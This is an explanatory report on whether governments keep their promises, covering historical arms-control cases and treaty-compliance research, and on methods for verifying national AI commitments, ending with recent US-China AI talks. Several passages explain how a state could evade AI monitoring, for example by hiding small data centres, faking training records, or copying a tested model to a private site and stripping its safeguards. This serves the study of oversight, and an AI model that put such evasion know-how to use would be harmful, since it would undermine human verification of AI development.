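The inspections ended in 2001, as planned, but the ban remained. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of having tested a new cruise missile with a forbidden range. American officials later said that Russia had tested it over a long distance from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for some tests, and over a shorter distance from a mobile one, to make the programme look legal. Russia denied that the missile could fly 500 kilometres and accused the United States of its own violations. The United States left the treaty in 2019. Inspectors might not have caught the new missile, because they had kept a permanent watch on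 only one Soviet factory, but it is still significant that the most serious alleged breach came after inspections ended.

Gorbachev's government let American inspectors live outside a missile factory while it ran its secret germ weapons programme. Comparing the two treaties therefore holds the country, political system and leader constant. It does not isolate the effect of inspections, because missiles are easier to count than germs and Gorbachev had decided that these missiles were not worth keeping. Still, anyone who had judged his promises by his character or political system would have been wrong about one of them.

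In August 1977 satellites spotted what looked like a South African nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. President Jimmy Carter announced that South Africa had assured him it had no nuclear explosives and did not intend to develop any. Nobody could check, and South Africa went on to build six bombs.

President F.W. de Klerk ordered South Africa's nuclear weapons dismantled around the end of 1989. The country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, but de Klerk did not publicly disclose the bombs until March 1993. Inspectors had to show that no weapons remained, without the original weapons or their designs to examine, because officials had destroyed both. Adolf von Baeckmann, Gary Dillon and Demetrius Perricos, who took part in the inspections, describe the work in *Nuclear Verification in South Africa*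 (1995).

The inspectors checked South Africa's declared uranium against the operating records of the plant that had enriched it. They interviewed staff, visited former weapons buildings, and watched workers make the Kalahari test shafts unusable. The government let them go almost anywhere at any time. They found no sign that it was hiding material or had kept part of the programme.

De Klerk had already decided to disarm because he wanted to end South Africa's isolation and the Soviet threat was fading, so inspections did not force the country to keep its promise. They mattered because they allowed foreigners to believe a government whose previous assurance had been false.

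### Growth figures and night-time lights

Seven cases can show how promises fail, but not whether dictatorships are generally less honest than democracies. Economic statistics allow a broader test because almost every government publishes them, and satellite measurements of light at night provide a rough check. Places usually give off more light as they grow richer.

The economist Luis Martínez used this in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022). He compared changes in light with official economic growth in 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. He then asked whether the same increase in light came with more reported growth in countries that the organisation Freedom House rated as less free. It did, and he estimated that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by as much as 35%. At that upper limit, a country whose economy really grew by 4% would report

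4 × 1.35 = 5.4%.

Martínez tested many innocent explanations for the gap, such as autocracies having different industries that produce more income for each unit of light, and they did not account for it. He also found that the gap was larger where governments had more reason to exaggerate and fewer institutions to stop them, which looks more like deceit than bad measurement.

His result is an average, but China, the main case here, may be an exception. In *China's GDP Growth May Be Understated* (2017), Hunter Clark, Maxim Pinkovskiy and Xavier Sala-i-Martin used night-time lights to decide how much weight to give various Chinese economic indicators, and found no sign that the official figures for the years they studied were too high. Growth figures are also weak evidence of how a government reports on its weapons, because it might exaggerate growth to impress its own people and still report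 accurately to a rival that it knows is watching.

### Do treaties change what states do?

Lawyers and political scientists have long observed that states obey most treaties most of the time. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that many breaches come from vague wording or a lack of means rather than a decision to cheat. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom were less optimistic in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They argued that states prefer to sign treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway, so a good record of compliance may mean only that the promises were easy to keep.

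A dispute over one financial rule shows how hard it is to tell the difference. Members of the International Monetary Fund can accept Article VIII of its treaty, which commits them not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign trade. Beth Simmons's *International Law and State Behavior* (2000) compared countries over roughly three decades and found that those that had accepted Article VIII were considerably less likely to impose restrictions than those that had not.

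In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), Jana von Stein re-examined the question with a statistical model that allowed for unmeasured reasons to join, such as a government's private commitment to open markets. In her analysis, the legal promise appeared to have little effect of its own. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year that her result depended on questionable assumptions. They matched countries that had made the promise with similar ones that had not, and again found a large effect. They added that a treaty can select governments already willing to comply and still restrain them afterwards.

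The dispute matters much more to someone deciding whether to write a treaty than to someone deciding whether to believe a signatory. If von Stein is right, accepting Article VIII did little to change governments' behaviour, but investors could still learn from it which governments meant to keep payments open. South Africa's acceptance of inspectors was informative for the same reason, though neither signal removed the commitment problem.

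If any government can sign a treaty without giving anything up, signing doesn't even show which governments are willing to comply. In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002), Oona Hathaway studied 166 countries over nearly 40 years. Countries that ratified human rights treaties did not reliably treat people better afterwards, and ratifying some treaties was associated with worse treatment. Hathaway suggested that, because monitoring is weak, governments can win praise for signing without changing what they do.

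Steven Hoffman and colleagues combined 224 studies of treaties in *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects* (2022). Treaties on trade and finance consistently worked, but those in other fields, including security and human rights, mostly did not. A means of enforcement was the only design feature that seemed able to improve them. The finding covers very different kinds of agreement and few arms treaties like the INF, so inspections may still help. But it suggests that detecting a violation may not be enough to end it, as with the missiles in the Spratlys, which stayed after satellites detected them.

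### Are democracies more believable?

In *Domestic Political Audience Costs and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), James Fearon argued that a leader who threatens another country in public and then backs down looks weak or incompetent at home. He called the resulting loss of support an "audience cost" and built a mathematical model of a crisis around it. In the model, the more a leader would lose by backing down, the more seriously the other side should take the threat. Fearon suggested that democratic leaders would lose more, because voters can remove them.

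Jessica Weeks argued in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008) that senior party members in many one-party states can remove a leader, as voters can in a democracy. Soviet leaders did this to Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. In military disputes after the Second World War, she found that targets of a threat or show of force responded with military action about as often against one-party states as against democracies. Threats from personal dictators, whose colleagues are too weak or frightened to punish them, were less convincing.

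In *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012), Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser questioned the evidence that democracies make more credible threats, pointing out that many disputes in the standard databases involved no real threat. They examined 210 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which one state made a demand of another and threatened force, and found that democracies got their way no more often than other states. This leaves little support for trusting a threat because a democracy made it, though audience costs may still exist, since democracies might choose harder demands.

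Weeks's reasoning suggests that China's promises were more believable when its leaders governed as a group. Xi abolished the presidential term limit in 2018 and has removed many senior officials, so his colleagues are now less able to punish him for breaking a promise.

Threats are also a poor guide to promises of restraint. Everyone can see whether a president who threatened war has gone to war, but voters and party elders cannot punish a leader for secretly building a weapon unless they find out. Even then they may not object, since many citizens might approve of cheating a rival.

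Research on military alliances comes closer, because an alliance is a promise. Brett Ashley Leeds, Andrew Long and Sara McLaughlin Mitchell found that when war tested an alliance between 1816 and 1944, states kept their promises about three-quarters of the time. In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), Leeds found that democracies were less likely than other states to break their promises. Erik Gartzke and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch reached the opposite conclusion in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (2004), partly because elections bring in leaders who do not share their predecessors' commitments. The evidence that democracies are more truthful about their growth is stronger than the evidence that they keep their promises to foreigners.

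### The missing denominator

Leeds and her colleagues could calculate a rate because they started with a list of alliances and looked up what happened to each. Nobody has such a list for secret weapons programmes or official denials. This section includes only cases that became known, and a broken promise is much more likely to become known than one a government quietly kept.

Suppose that governments make 1,000 promises of restraint and break 100 of them. Investigators discover 40 of the breaches, and historians write about them all. They also write about nine of the 900 kept promises, perhaps because inspectors did something interesting. A reader of the histories would see 49 cases, of which

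40 / 49 ≈ 82%

were broken, although the true rate was 10%. The numbers are invented, and the error can also run the other way. The 60 breaches that nobody discovered would pass for kept promises in any official count, and more of them would probably come from closed countries.

The same distortion affects the comparison between inspected and uninspected promises. Governments that plan to cheat tend to refuse inspectors, as the Soviet Union and later Russia did with germ weapons. Inspected promises would therefore look better even if inspection changed nobody's behaviour. The cases can support the narrower claim that inspection gives other governments better evidence of whether a promise is being kept. By 1991 the Americans knew how many missiles the Soviet Union had destroyed, because their own inspectors had watched. Sixteen years after the germ weapons ban took effect, Gorbachev was still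 denying that his programme existed, and the Americans knew that it did only because a man who worked in it had left.

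## How could outsiders check a government's AI commitments?

American inspectors could watch the Soviet Union destroy its missiles because a missile is large and has one purpose. An AI chip looks the same whether it is forecasting the weather or planning a cyberattack, but outsiders can look for signs that a developer is training one of the most capable models. This training takes thousands of chips running for months. The chips come from very few factories, fill large buildings and use as much electricity as a town.

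It is much harder to find out why a government is using a model, so some of its promises about AI are much easier to check than others.

| Promise | Traces it leaves | How well outsiders could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Not to train models above a set size | Chips, buildings, power use, months of computing | Well at large declared sites, poorly at small hidden ones |
| To test models before releasing them | The models themselves, test records | Well, if the testers can examine the right model |
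| To keep people in control | Stop buttons, permissions, records of approvals | Partly; equipment is easier to inspect than judgement |
| Not to meddle in other countries' politics | Fake accounts, leaked plans | Sometimes, after the victims notice |
| To use AI only for defence | Few, until an attack | Hardly at all |

Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but neither government has explained how anyone would monitor this, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. An inspector could watch an officer press a stop button, but would have to be in the room during a real war to learn whether officers think before they approve the AI's recommendations.

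Governments can make a promise easier to check by turning it into a rule about models, data and computer code. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give an example: states could require developers to test every frontier model for whether it helps people obtain weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with any unmanageable risk before releasing it widely. Their study, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, covers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Inspectors would have to answer four questions about such projects:

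- Did the declared computers do the work that the state says they did?
- Did that work follow the rules?
- Did those computers also do anything that the state left out?
- Does the state have other computers that it has not declared?

A state that wants to cheat will look for the violation that inspectors are least likely to detect. Suppose inspectors would catch 95% of false reports about declared computers but find only 30% of hidden data centres. A state that builds a hidden data centre then runs a 30% risk of being caught, and better checks on its declared computers will not raise that risk.

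Researchers have proposed many methods. The table gives the main ones, with their readiness in late 2026.

| Method | What it can detect | Secrets at risk | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Large undeclared sites | Few | In use |
| Intelligence | Potentially any breach | Potentially anything | In use |
| Chip inventories | Chips missing from declared sites | Who owns how many chips, and where | Incomplete |
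| Data-centre inspections | Missing or extra chips, tampering | Layout and equipment | Possible now |
| Security features in chips | The code and data a chip has used | Few, if the security holds | On sale, but probably breakable |
| Devices beside chips | Work that does not match the state's account | Few, if both sides can trust the device | Mostly designs |
| Re-running samples of work | False accounts of how a model was made | Models and data, unless a secure facility protects them | Research stage |
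| Interviews and whistleblowers | Breaches that staff know about | Whatever staff reveal | Possible now |

### Finding the computers

Data centres turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so they need a lot of cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph without anyone's permission. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) consider a site with 10,000 H100s, an AI chip Nvidia released in 2022. It would draw about 10 megawatts, as much as roughly 8,000 American homes. The building could be quite small, so large cooling towers would look out of place beside it. But a site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

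The researcher Joshua Clymer tested whether software could find data centres in satellite images. It found every one in his sample above 10 megawatts and none below. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the 10-megawatt limit comes from this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better. The limit also applies only when states are not hiding their sites. If a state disguised them, they think outsiders could not rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

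Even the lower figure is enough to matter. An H100 in normal use performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second. The largest Chinese training run that ChinaTalk found took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, and 10,000 H100s could do that in

2 × 10²⁵ / (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 5 × 10⁶ seconds,

or about 58 days. A site with 1,000 chips would need about 19 months.

Intelligence agencies can look for smaller sites by recruiting informants, intercepting messages and hacking. They can also learn what a site is for, which overhead photographs rarely show. But an agency often can't publish its evidence without exposing its sources, so other countries have to decide whether to take its word, and many would hesitate to trust the CIA about China or China's Ministry of State Security about the United States.

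*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours tracking chips over searching for secret buildings, partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites. Monitors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a declared data centre. This is feasible because so few companies are involved in making advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced ones, three firms make the special memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. But China is building its own chip industry, so Chinese factories would have to admit monitors too.

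The main weakness of an inventory is the chips that companies have already sold. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the world had 20.2 million advanced AI chips and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming the owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest but might leave about a million unaccounted for, enough to fill a hundred sites of 10,000 chips each.

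New chips could report their own location. A chip would exchange signals with servers in known places, and the servers would time its replies. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be no more than

200,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,000 kilometres

away. The servers would know the region but not the building, which a state might find easier to accept than a visit. However, each chip would prove its identity with a secret digital key. If someone extracted the key, another device could answer in the chip's place, and Scher and Thiergart think chips need better protection against this.

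### Looking inside a data centre

Inspectors could start visiting data centres as soon as governments let them in. They would count the chips, compare them with the state's list and install cameras to show whether anyone removes chips later. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such inspections as usable today but points out that they take a lot of labour and can't monitor a site continuously. Some visits could take place by video. In one version, an auditor tells a person at the site where to walk and what to film. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes this method as relatively established.

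A visiting inspector can count chips but can't see what they are computing. The chips themselves could record this. Many already have "secure boot", which lets a chip start only with approved software, and inspectors could require software that logs every job. Some chips also offer "confidential computing", which lets two parties run an agreed program on secret data without showing each other the data. An inspector could then test a state's model without seeing it, and the state could not see the test questions in advance. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, according to Baker and colleagues.

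A chip can record its own work more completely than any outside observer could, but the record is reliable only if nobody has tampered with the chip. Secure chips have a poor security record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high official rating. A government would have far greater resources and years alone with the hardware, and makers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after selling the chip. A government might also distrust chips designed by a rival country's companies.

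Inspectors could avoid relying on the AI chips by placing their own devices beside them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for one that monitors the cables connecting a data centre to the outside world. The device calculates hashes of all the data that passes through. These are short codes that change if anyone alters the data. The inspectors receive only the codes, and the state keeps the data. Later, the inspectors choose some codes at random, and the state has to produce the matching data in a secure facility, which checks whether the work was permitted without showing the inspectors the data.

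Optical splitters let both sides observe the same signals, so neither has to trust a processor that the other has built. Cankaya's team expected a demonstration device to cost about as much as paying a few engineers for a few months. Their paper presents a design but no results from a working device. The design covers only the signals that enter and leave, so a state could still run a forbidden program inside and keep the results there.

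Simpler sensors could measure how much power the chips use. If the declared work should have taken 60% of a data centre's capacity but the power readings indicate 90%, the state would need to explain the difference. Such estimates are rough, so a small project could fall within the margin of error and go undetected.

Inspectors could also limit what the chips can do. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections to each other but a very slow one to the outside. A group could still answer users' questions, because text requires little data, but it could not efficiently join a large training run, in which chips constantly exchange large amounts of data. The setup would need only small changes to existing equipment, and the inspectors would never see the state's code. Its weakness is that researchers keep finding ways to train models over slower connections.

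### Repeating the work

If a state says what data and program it used to train a model, inspectors can repeat part of the training and see whether they get the same result. *Trusting What You Cannot See* applies this idea to companies' AI services. In this 2026 protocol, the company divides its computation into blocks and records the state of the model at the start and end of each. A customer picks a block, runs it again on protected hardware and compares the results, allowing for small differences in how chips round numbers.

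Inspectors would need a computing facility that both governments trusted. A state might also pass the test with an invented record of work it had never done, so Baker and colleagues call for further tests to detect such records. A mathematical proof that a computer had run a particular model would make some of the repetition unnecessary. But such proofs remain "egregiously expensive" for AI, according to IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) is an attempt at a method that needs less computation and would work even for large models.

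### How many checks are enough?

Inspectors don't have to examine everything. Suppose that a state declares 100,000 chips and that 5% of them hold evidence of a breach, such as records of a forbidden training run. A random check has a 95% chance of landing on an innocent chip. The chance that 60 checks find at least one guilty chip is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%.

If only 1% of the chips hold evidence, inspectors need about 300 checks for the same result:

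1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

As a rule of thumb, the number of chips inspectors need to check is three divided by the fraction of chips being used in violation of the commitment. The total number of chips makes almost no difference, so 60 checks would work about as well in a country with a million chips, which helps keep inspection costs down.

The inspectors must choose the chips themselves and recognise the evidence when they see it. If they overlook half of the evidence, their chance of finding any in 60 checks falls from 95% to 78%, and they need about 120 checks to get back to 95%.

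These checks cannot find a breach on chips the state has not declared, however many checks are made. Suppose the state declares 95,000 chips that it uses as promised and keeps another 5,000 in a building it does not mention. Inspectors could examine all 95,000 and find no breach. The hidden building would draw only about 5 megawatts, so satellites might miss it too.

### People who know

A government that hides its AI facilities still needs staff to run them, and any of those people could report a breach. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google named 1,254 for Gemini, according to Baker and colleagues. If each of 287 people had a 1% chance of reporting a breach, and they decided independently, the chance that at least one would report it is 94%. With a team of 20, it falls to 18%. These odds are only illustrative, but a cheating government would have reason to keep the team small.

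Governments could agree to let employees see what their employer had told inspectors and report anything false. Baker and colleagues suggest anonymous reports, financial rewards and regular in-person meetings, which would help inspectors notice if an employee disappeared or seemed afraid to talk. Inspectors could also interview staff who did not want to reveal anything, since people who are lying together may contradict one another. The questions would stay within agreed limits to protect secrets unrelated to the agreement.

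These programmes could start sooner than most technical methods, but they work only if people dare to talk. China widened its espionage law in 2023 to cover data and documents related to national security, so an engineer who spoke to foreign inspectors might face prosecution as a spy. The government would have to exempt such conversations by law, and the engineer would have to believe that the exemption would last. Americans who work on secret projects also risk prison if they reveal them. Edward Snowden, who exposed the NSA's collection of phone records, still faces espionage charges in the United States. AI may weaken this method further, because a government that automates more of its research will need fewer people who could reveal it.

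### Why six layers?

Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle answer all four of the inspectors' questions:

1. security features in the chips;
2. devices that record the data passing between chips;
3. power meters and similar sensors, together with re-running samples of the declared work;
4. whistleblower programmes;
5. interviews with staff;
6. national intelligence.

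In one proposal, satellite images and searches for hidden sites are only useful extras, because a determined state could evade them. Inspectors would still have to visit declared sites to check the equipment, and records tracing each chip from the factory would support the second and third layers of verification.

Several imperfect layers can add up to a good system. If each had only a 40% chance of catching a breach and they worked independently, the chance that at least one of the six would succeed is

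1 − 0.6⁶ ≈ 95%.

In practice, a single cause can make several layers fail at once. Workers' fear weakens both interviews and whistleblowing, and a flaw in one kind of chip could affect data centres across a whole country. If all six layers always failed together, the chance of detection would be no better than 40%. The proposal therefore combines methods that depend on hardware with methods that depend on people.

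The layers can also strengthen one another. A government that wanted to alter its chips secretly would need engineers to do it, and any of them might reveal it. A government that built a data centre under water to hide it from satellites would have to hire one of the few companies that know how, and foreign intelligence agencies could monitor those companies.

But only the three layers that depend on people could begin soon. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress, and in early 2025 few people were working on the specific problems they list. One popular proposal would seal AI chips in a tamper-proof case with a separate processor that monitors them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes this design in detail but lists both the case and the processor as future projects.

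Scher and Thiergart also think that most of the methods they examined need years of development, but they are hopeful because governments can often make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more access. An agreement signed next year would therefore need more inspectors in data centres than one signed in ten years, and governments would find it harder to accept.

### Secrets and costs

A government has good reason to fear that inspections could lead to the theft of its AI models. A stolen model is ready to run, while a rival that stole a missile design would still have to build the missiles. Monitoring devices could also be built to spy on a data centre or sabotage it.

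One option is to run the checks in a facility that the inspecting and inspected governments both guard. The inspectors would provide and protect the computers so that the inspected state could not falsify the results. That state would control everything that left the building, perhaps releasing only the word "pass" or "fail". Both sides would examine the design of each monitoring device and take apart a random selection of the devices. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted comparable risks when they told each other where their nuclear weapons were based.

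This would protect secrets only as well as the guards and equipment did. A single "fail" might also start an international dispute without revealing what had gone wrong. Inspectors would then want to see more, just when the state had most reason to refuse. Baker and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on a series of steps, from a request for an explanation to more intrusive checks and a temporary shutdown.

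Verification could also give the inspectors too much power. Some proposed devices would stop a chip from working unless it regularly received proof that its owner was obeying the rules. A foreign government that controlled such a switch could shut down hospitals and banks that relied on the same data centre. The designers would require several parties to approve a shutdown, but a country that expected a war might not find that reassuring.

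The cost of checking a government's AI commitments depends heavily on the method. Nvidia sold nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023, and replacing that many with more secure ones at $30,000 each would cost about $120 billion. Governments could save most of that by adding devices to existing chips, perhaps one for each rack of servers if they accepted a larger margin of error. Interviews and random inspections would cost far less.

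### Smaller computers and copied models

The technical methods work best while dangerous AI needs enormous computers, and that may not last. Developers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with fewer calculations, and chips keep getting faster. In a few years, a site that is too small to matter today might be able to train a dangerous model.

Governments could respond by inspecting smaller sites. According to estimates that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors could plausibly visit every site above 10 megawatts, but covering all those above 0.1 megawatts would require a huge organisation. The proposals that set a strict limit on training runs differ by up to a factor of a thousand, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ calculations. A low limit would affect many more businesses.

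Baker and colleagues accept that no government could enforce a fixed limit for ever. They think verification should cover the most advanced models and give countries time to prepare defences before everyone can build something similar. This aim is modest but useful, because a country that knew about a new hacking ability a year before criminals had it could repair a lot of software.

Copies of a model are harder to control, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. An intelligence service could train a model openly, pass every test, then move a copy to a small private site and remove its safeguards. Devices in or beside the chips might prevent this by keeping the model encrypted whenever it left approved hardware. This would require secure hardware from the start and would not work for open-weight models, so an agreement that relied on it would also have to restrict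 the publication of the most dangerous models.

### Military sites

Other countries worry most about promises that cover armies, but armies are the least likely to admit inspectors. Much military AI is also too small for these methods. A drone can recognise targets with a single chip, and its software can change overnight. An engineer could remove the requirement for a person's permission to fire the day after inspectors confirmed it was there.

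Chip inventories could make commitments easier to check without opening military bases to inspectors. If monitors tracked every advanced chip from the factory onwards, two governments could agree that each might keep a fixed number in closed military sites. Neither would know what the other's chips were doing, but each would know roughly how large a model the other could train. There may be no limit that is low enough to rule out the largest training runs and high enough for generals to accept.

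A state can also pass every inspection and still be dangerous, because the agreed rules may miss the danger. Inspectors might confirm that a model scored below the limit on a test of biological knowledge, even if the test is a poor guide to whether the model could help a terrorist. Researchers still disagree about how to measure many of these risks, and better hardware won't resolve that disagreement.

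Chinese and Western researchers have begun to examine such problems together. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that verification could let the two countries cooperate on more cross-border risks. The two governments planned in November to discuss sharing ways of testing advanced AI, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), but letting inspectors into data centres would be a much larger step.

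### Checking without permission

Outsiders can already test any model that a company offers to the public, without waiting for an agreement. Open-weight models suit this best, because testers can run them on their own computers, where the developer can't see the questions or change the answers. A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers might recognise the testers and treat them differently.

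Even when everyone is honest, tests of public models show how a model behaves but not always why. If a model gives dangerous advice, testers may not be able to tell whether the developer never added safeguards or added some that failed. Testers also learn nothing about models that a government keeps to itself, including a version of a public model that an army has retrained.

Money also limits how much governments can test. According to Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, the US Commerce Department's testing centre has an annual budget of only $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute. They add that China has no specialised central body for this work and divides supervision among several agencies. Universities and companies can repeat many of the tests, but they have less access to the secret information experts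 would need to judge advice on building a weapon, for example.

Procurement records can reveal some of what a government keeps from the public. When a ministry or an army invites companies to bid for a contract, the notice may include the buyer's name, a description of the product and the delivery location. Researchers can compare these notices with building permits, job advertisements and satellite images. Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate large data centres that held about 15% of the world's advanced AI chips.

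These records are more useful for disproving a promise than for confirming one. If a government says it never uses AI to manipulate foreign opinion, a police tender for software that runs fake accounts in another country's language would be strong evidence against that claim. The absence of such a tender would mean little, because the purchase might be secret. A tender also shows only what an agency wanted, and the supplier may never have delivered it. Governments can also close the records. In 2023 several Chinese data services cut off many foreign users from company information and academic work. The United States publishes a great deal about military spending but keeps secret programmes out of the public accounts.

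Outsiders can also check whether companies follow a government's published rules. Researchers could randomly sample 200 chatbots from Chinese app stores and check whether each is in the public list of registered services. They could file complaints and time the replies. They could also check test images from many apps for the required label. If 900 of 1,000 images carried it, the true rate would probably lie between 88% and 92%. Repeating these checks every few months would show whether enforcement was improving, without relying on the regulator's figures.

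Researchers can do something similar in the United States. California makes the largest developers publish their safety procedures, so researchers can compare a company's promises with the test results it releases alongside each new model. They would have to take the company's word for some of those results. In both countries, researchers could audit only what the rules cover.

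## What have the United States and China agreed, and can it be checked?

The United States and China develop most of the world's strongest AI. Since 2024 they have made each other a few promises about it, but they have not announced any way of checking those promises. Researchers can audit a public chatbot without a government's permission, but before anyone can inspect a missile command or a secret laboratory, governments must agree on what they promise and whom they will let in.

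### Geneva and Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their officials would discuss AI. The officials met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and each government published its own account. The Americans said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese said they had protested against American restrictions on their AI industry and wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI. The two sides issued no joint statement and set no date for a second meeting.

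Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. Both governments reported that the leaders had affirmed the need for humans to control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The leaders also said countries should develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible" manner, a phrase from China's 2021 position paper.

### The dialogue under Trump

Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 was the first to China by a US president since 2017, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). China's foreign ministry announced that he and Xi Jinping had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The dialogue was expected to end a two-year freeze, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from Concordia AI's newsletter.

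China did not say in its announcement what the dialogue would cover. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would aim to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, had hinted at a wider agenda when he urged both countries to "check brakes before setting off".

Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they began after about 18. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that officials still had no firm date. Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). Xinhua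 reported only that the two men had discussed AI issues. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that the talks excluded chip export controls and that Beijing did not say at first whether it accepted the proposal.

Xi and Trump met in Washington a few days later. According to the White House fact sheet quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, would hold the next exchange by November, and had agreed to set up a "communication channel for SI incidents". InfoCom, a Greek technology site, pointed out that the fact sheet did not specify when the channel would open, which incidents it would cover or what each side would tell the other.

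China's one-page statement confirmed the dialogue and the channel, but it too gave little detail, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The two governments differed over what to call the technology. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", instead of "artificial intelligence". A Chinese spokesperson said only that Beijing respected the American wording, according to Al Bayan, a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates. The term could matter in a dispute over what the two governments had promised. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so a government could claim that the agreement didn't cover an accident with an ordinary AI agent.

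Trump's remarks left it unclear what China had asked for. Before the summit, he wrote that China shared his wish to leave AI alone, according to Khaleej Times. Afterwards, he told reporters that the Chinese "want to stop our progress" and that he was "not looking to open it up" to them because America was at least a year ahead.

The leaders had announced the channel, but its details apparently remained unsettled after the summit. On 3 October, Brown (2026) reported in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* that Bessent "plans to propose" a notification process and thought Beijing would agree. Bessent may have given the interview before the summit, though, so the report may have been out of date.

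### Shenzhen

In a speech the Treasury released on 10 November, Bessent said of the next meeting, "We also expect to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to discuss how to keep human judgement in command of the technology. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) adds that each country would be able to alert the other promptly to serious incidents involving its own models.

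Xinhua's report on the speech, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), mentions the dialogue and its general purpose but not the exchange of testing methods or the alerts. The omission may mean nothing, since this was a short article about a gala dinner. Still, "expect" expresses one government's forecast, which the other had not publicly confirmed.

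Trump and Xi met on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi called on both countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese account also included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported. TechRadar went further than these accounts, reporting an agreement to keep people involved in military decisions. The White House had not yet published its own account when the Singapore broadcaster CNA published *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

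Neither government appears to have announced a separate November round for AI specialists. The Korea Times suggested in September that the promised "next exchange" might be the leaders' meeting. If so, the two governments could say they had met the deadline even if no experts had compared tests.

### What would count as a breach?

| Commitment | What would count as a breach | Who could detect it | Checking agreed |
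|---|---|---|---|
| Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024) | A system that could order a launch by itself | Insiders, possibly spies | None announced |
| Hold another exchange on AI by November 2026 | No exchange by then, though nobody defined "exchange" | Both governments; the public, if they announce it | None announced |
| Set up an incident channel (September 2026) | Never setting it up, though there is no deadline; later, perhaps, hiding a serious incident | Both governments; for a hidden incident, victims or whistleblowers | None announced |
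| Sign a memorandum on military crisis communications (September 2026) | Failing to sign it | Anyone, if the governments publish it | None announced |
| Exchange testing methods (expected by Bessent, November 2026) | None yet, because China has not publicly promised it | The two governments | None announced |
| Keep people involved in military decisions that use AI (reported, November 2026) | Unclear without an agreed text | Insiders | None announced |

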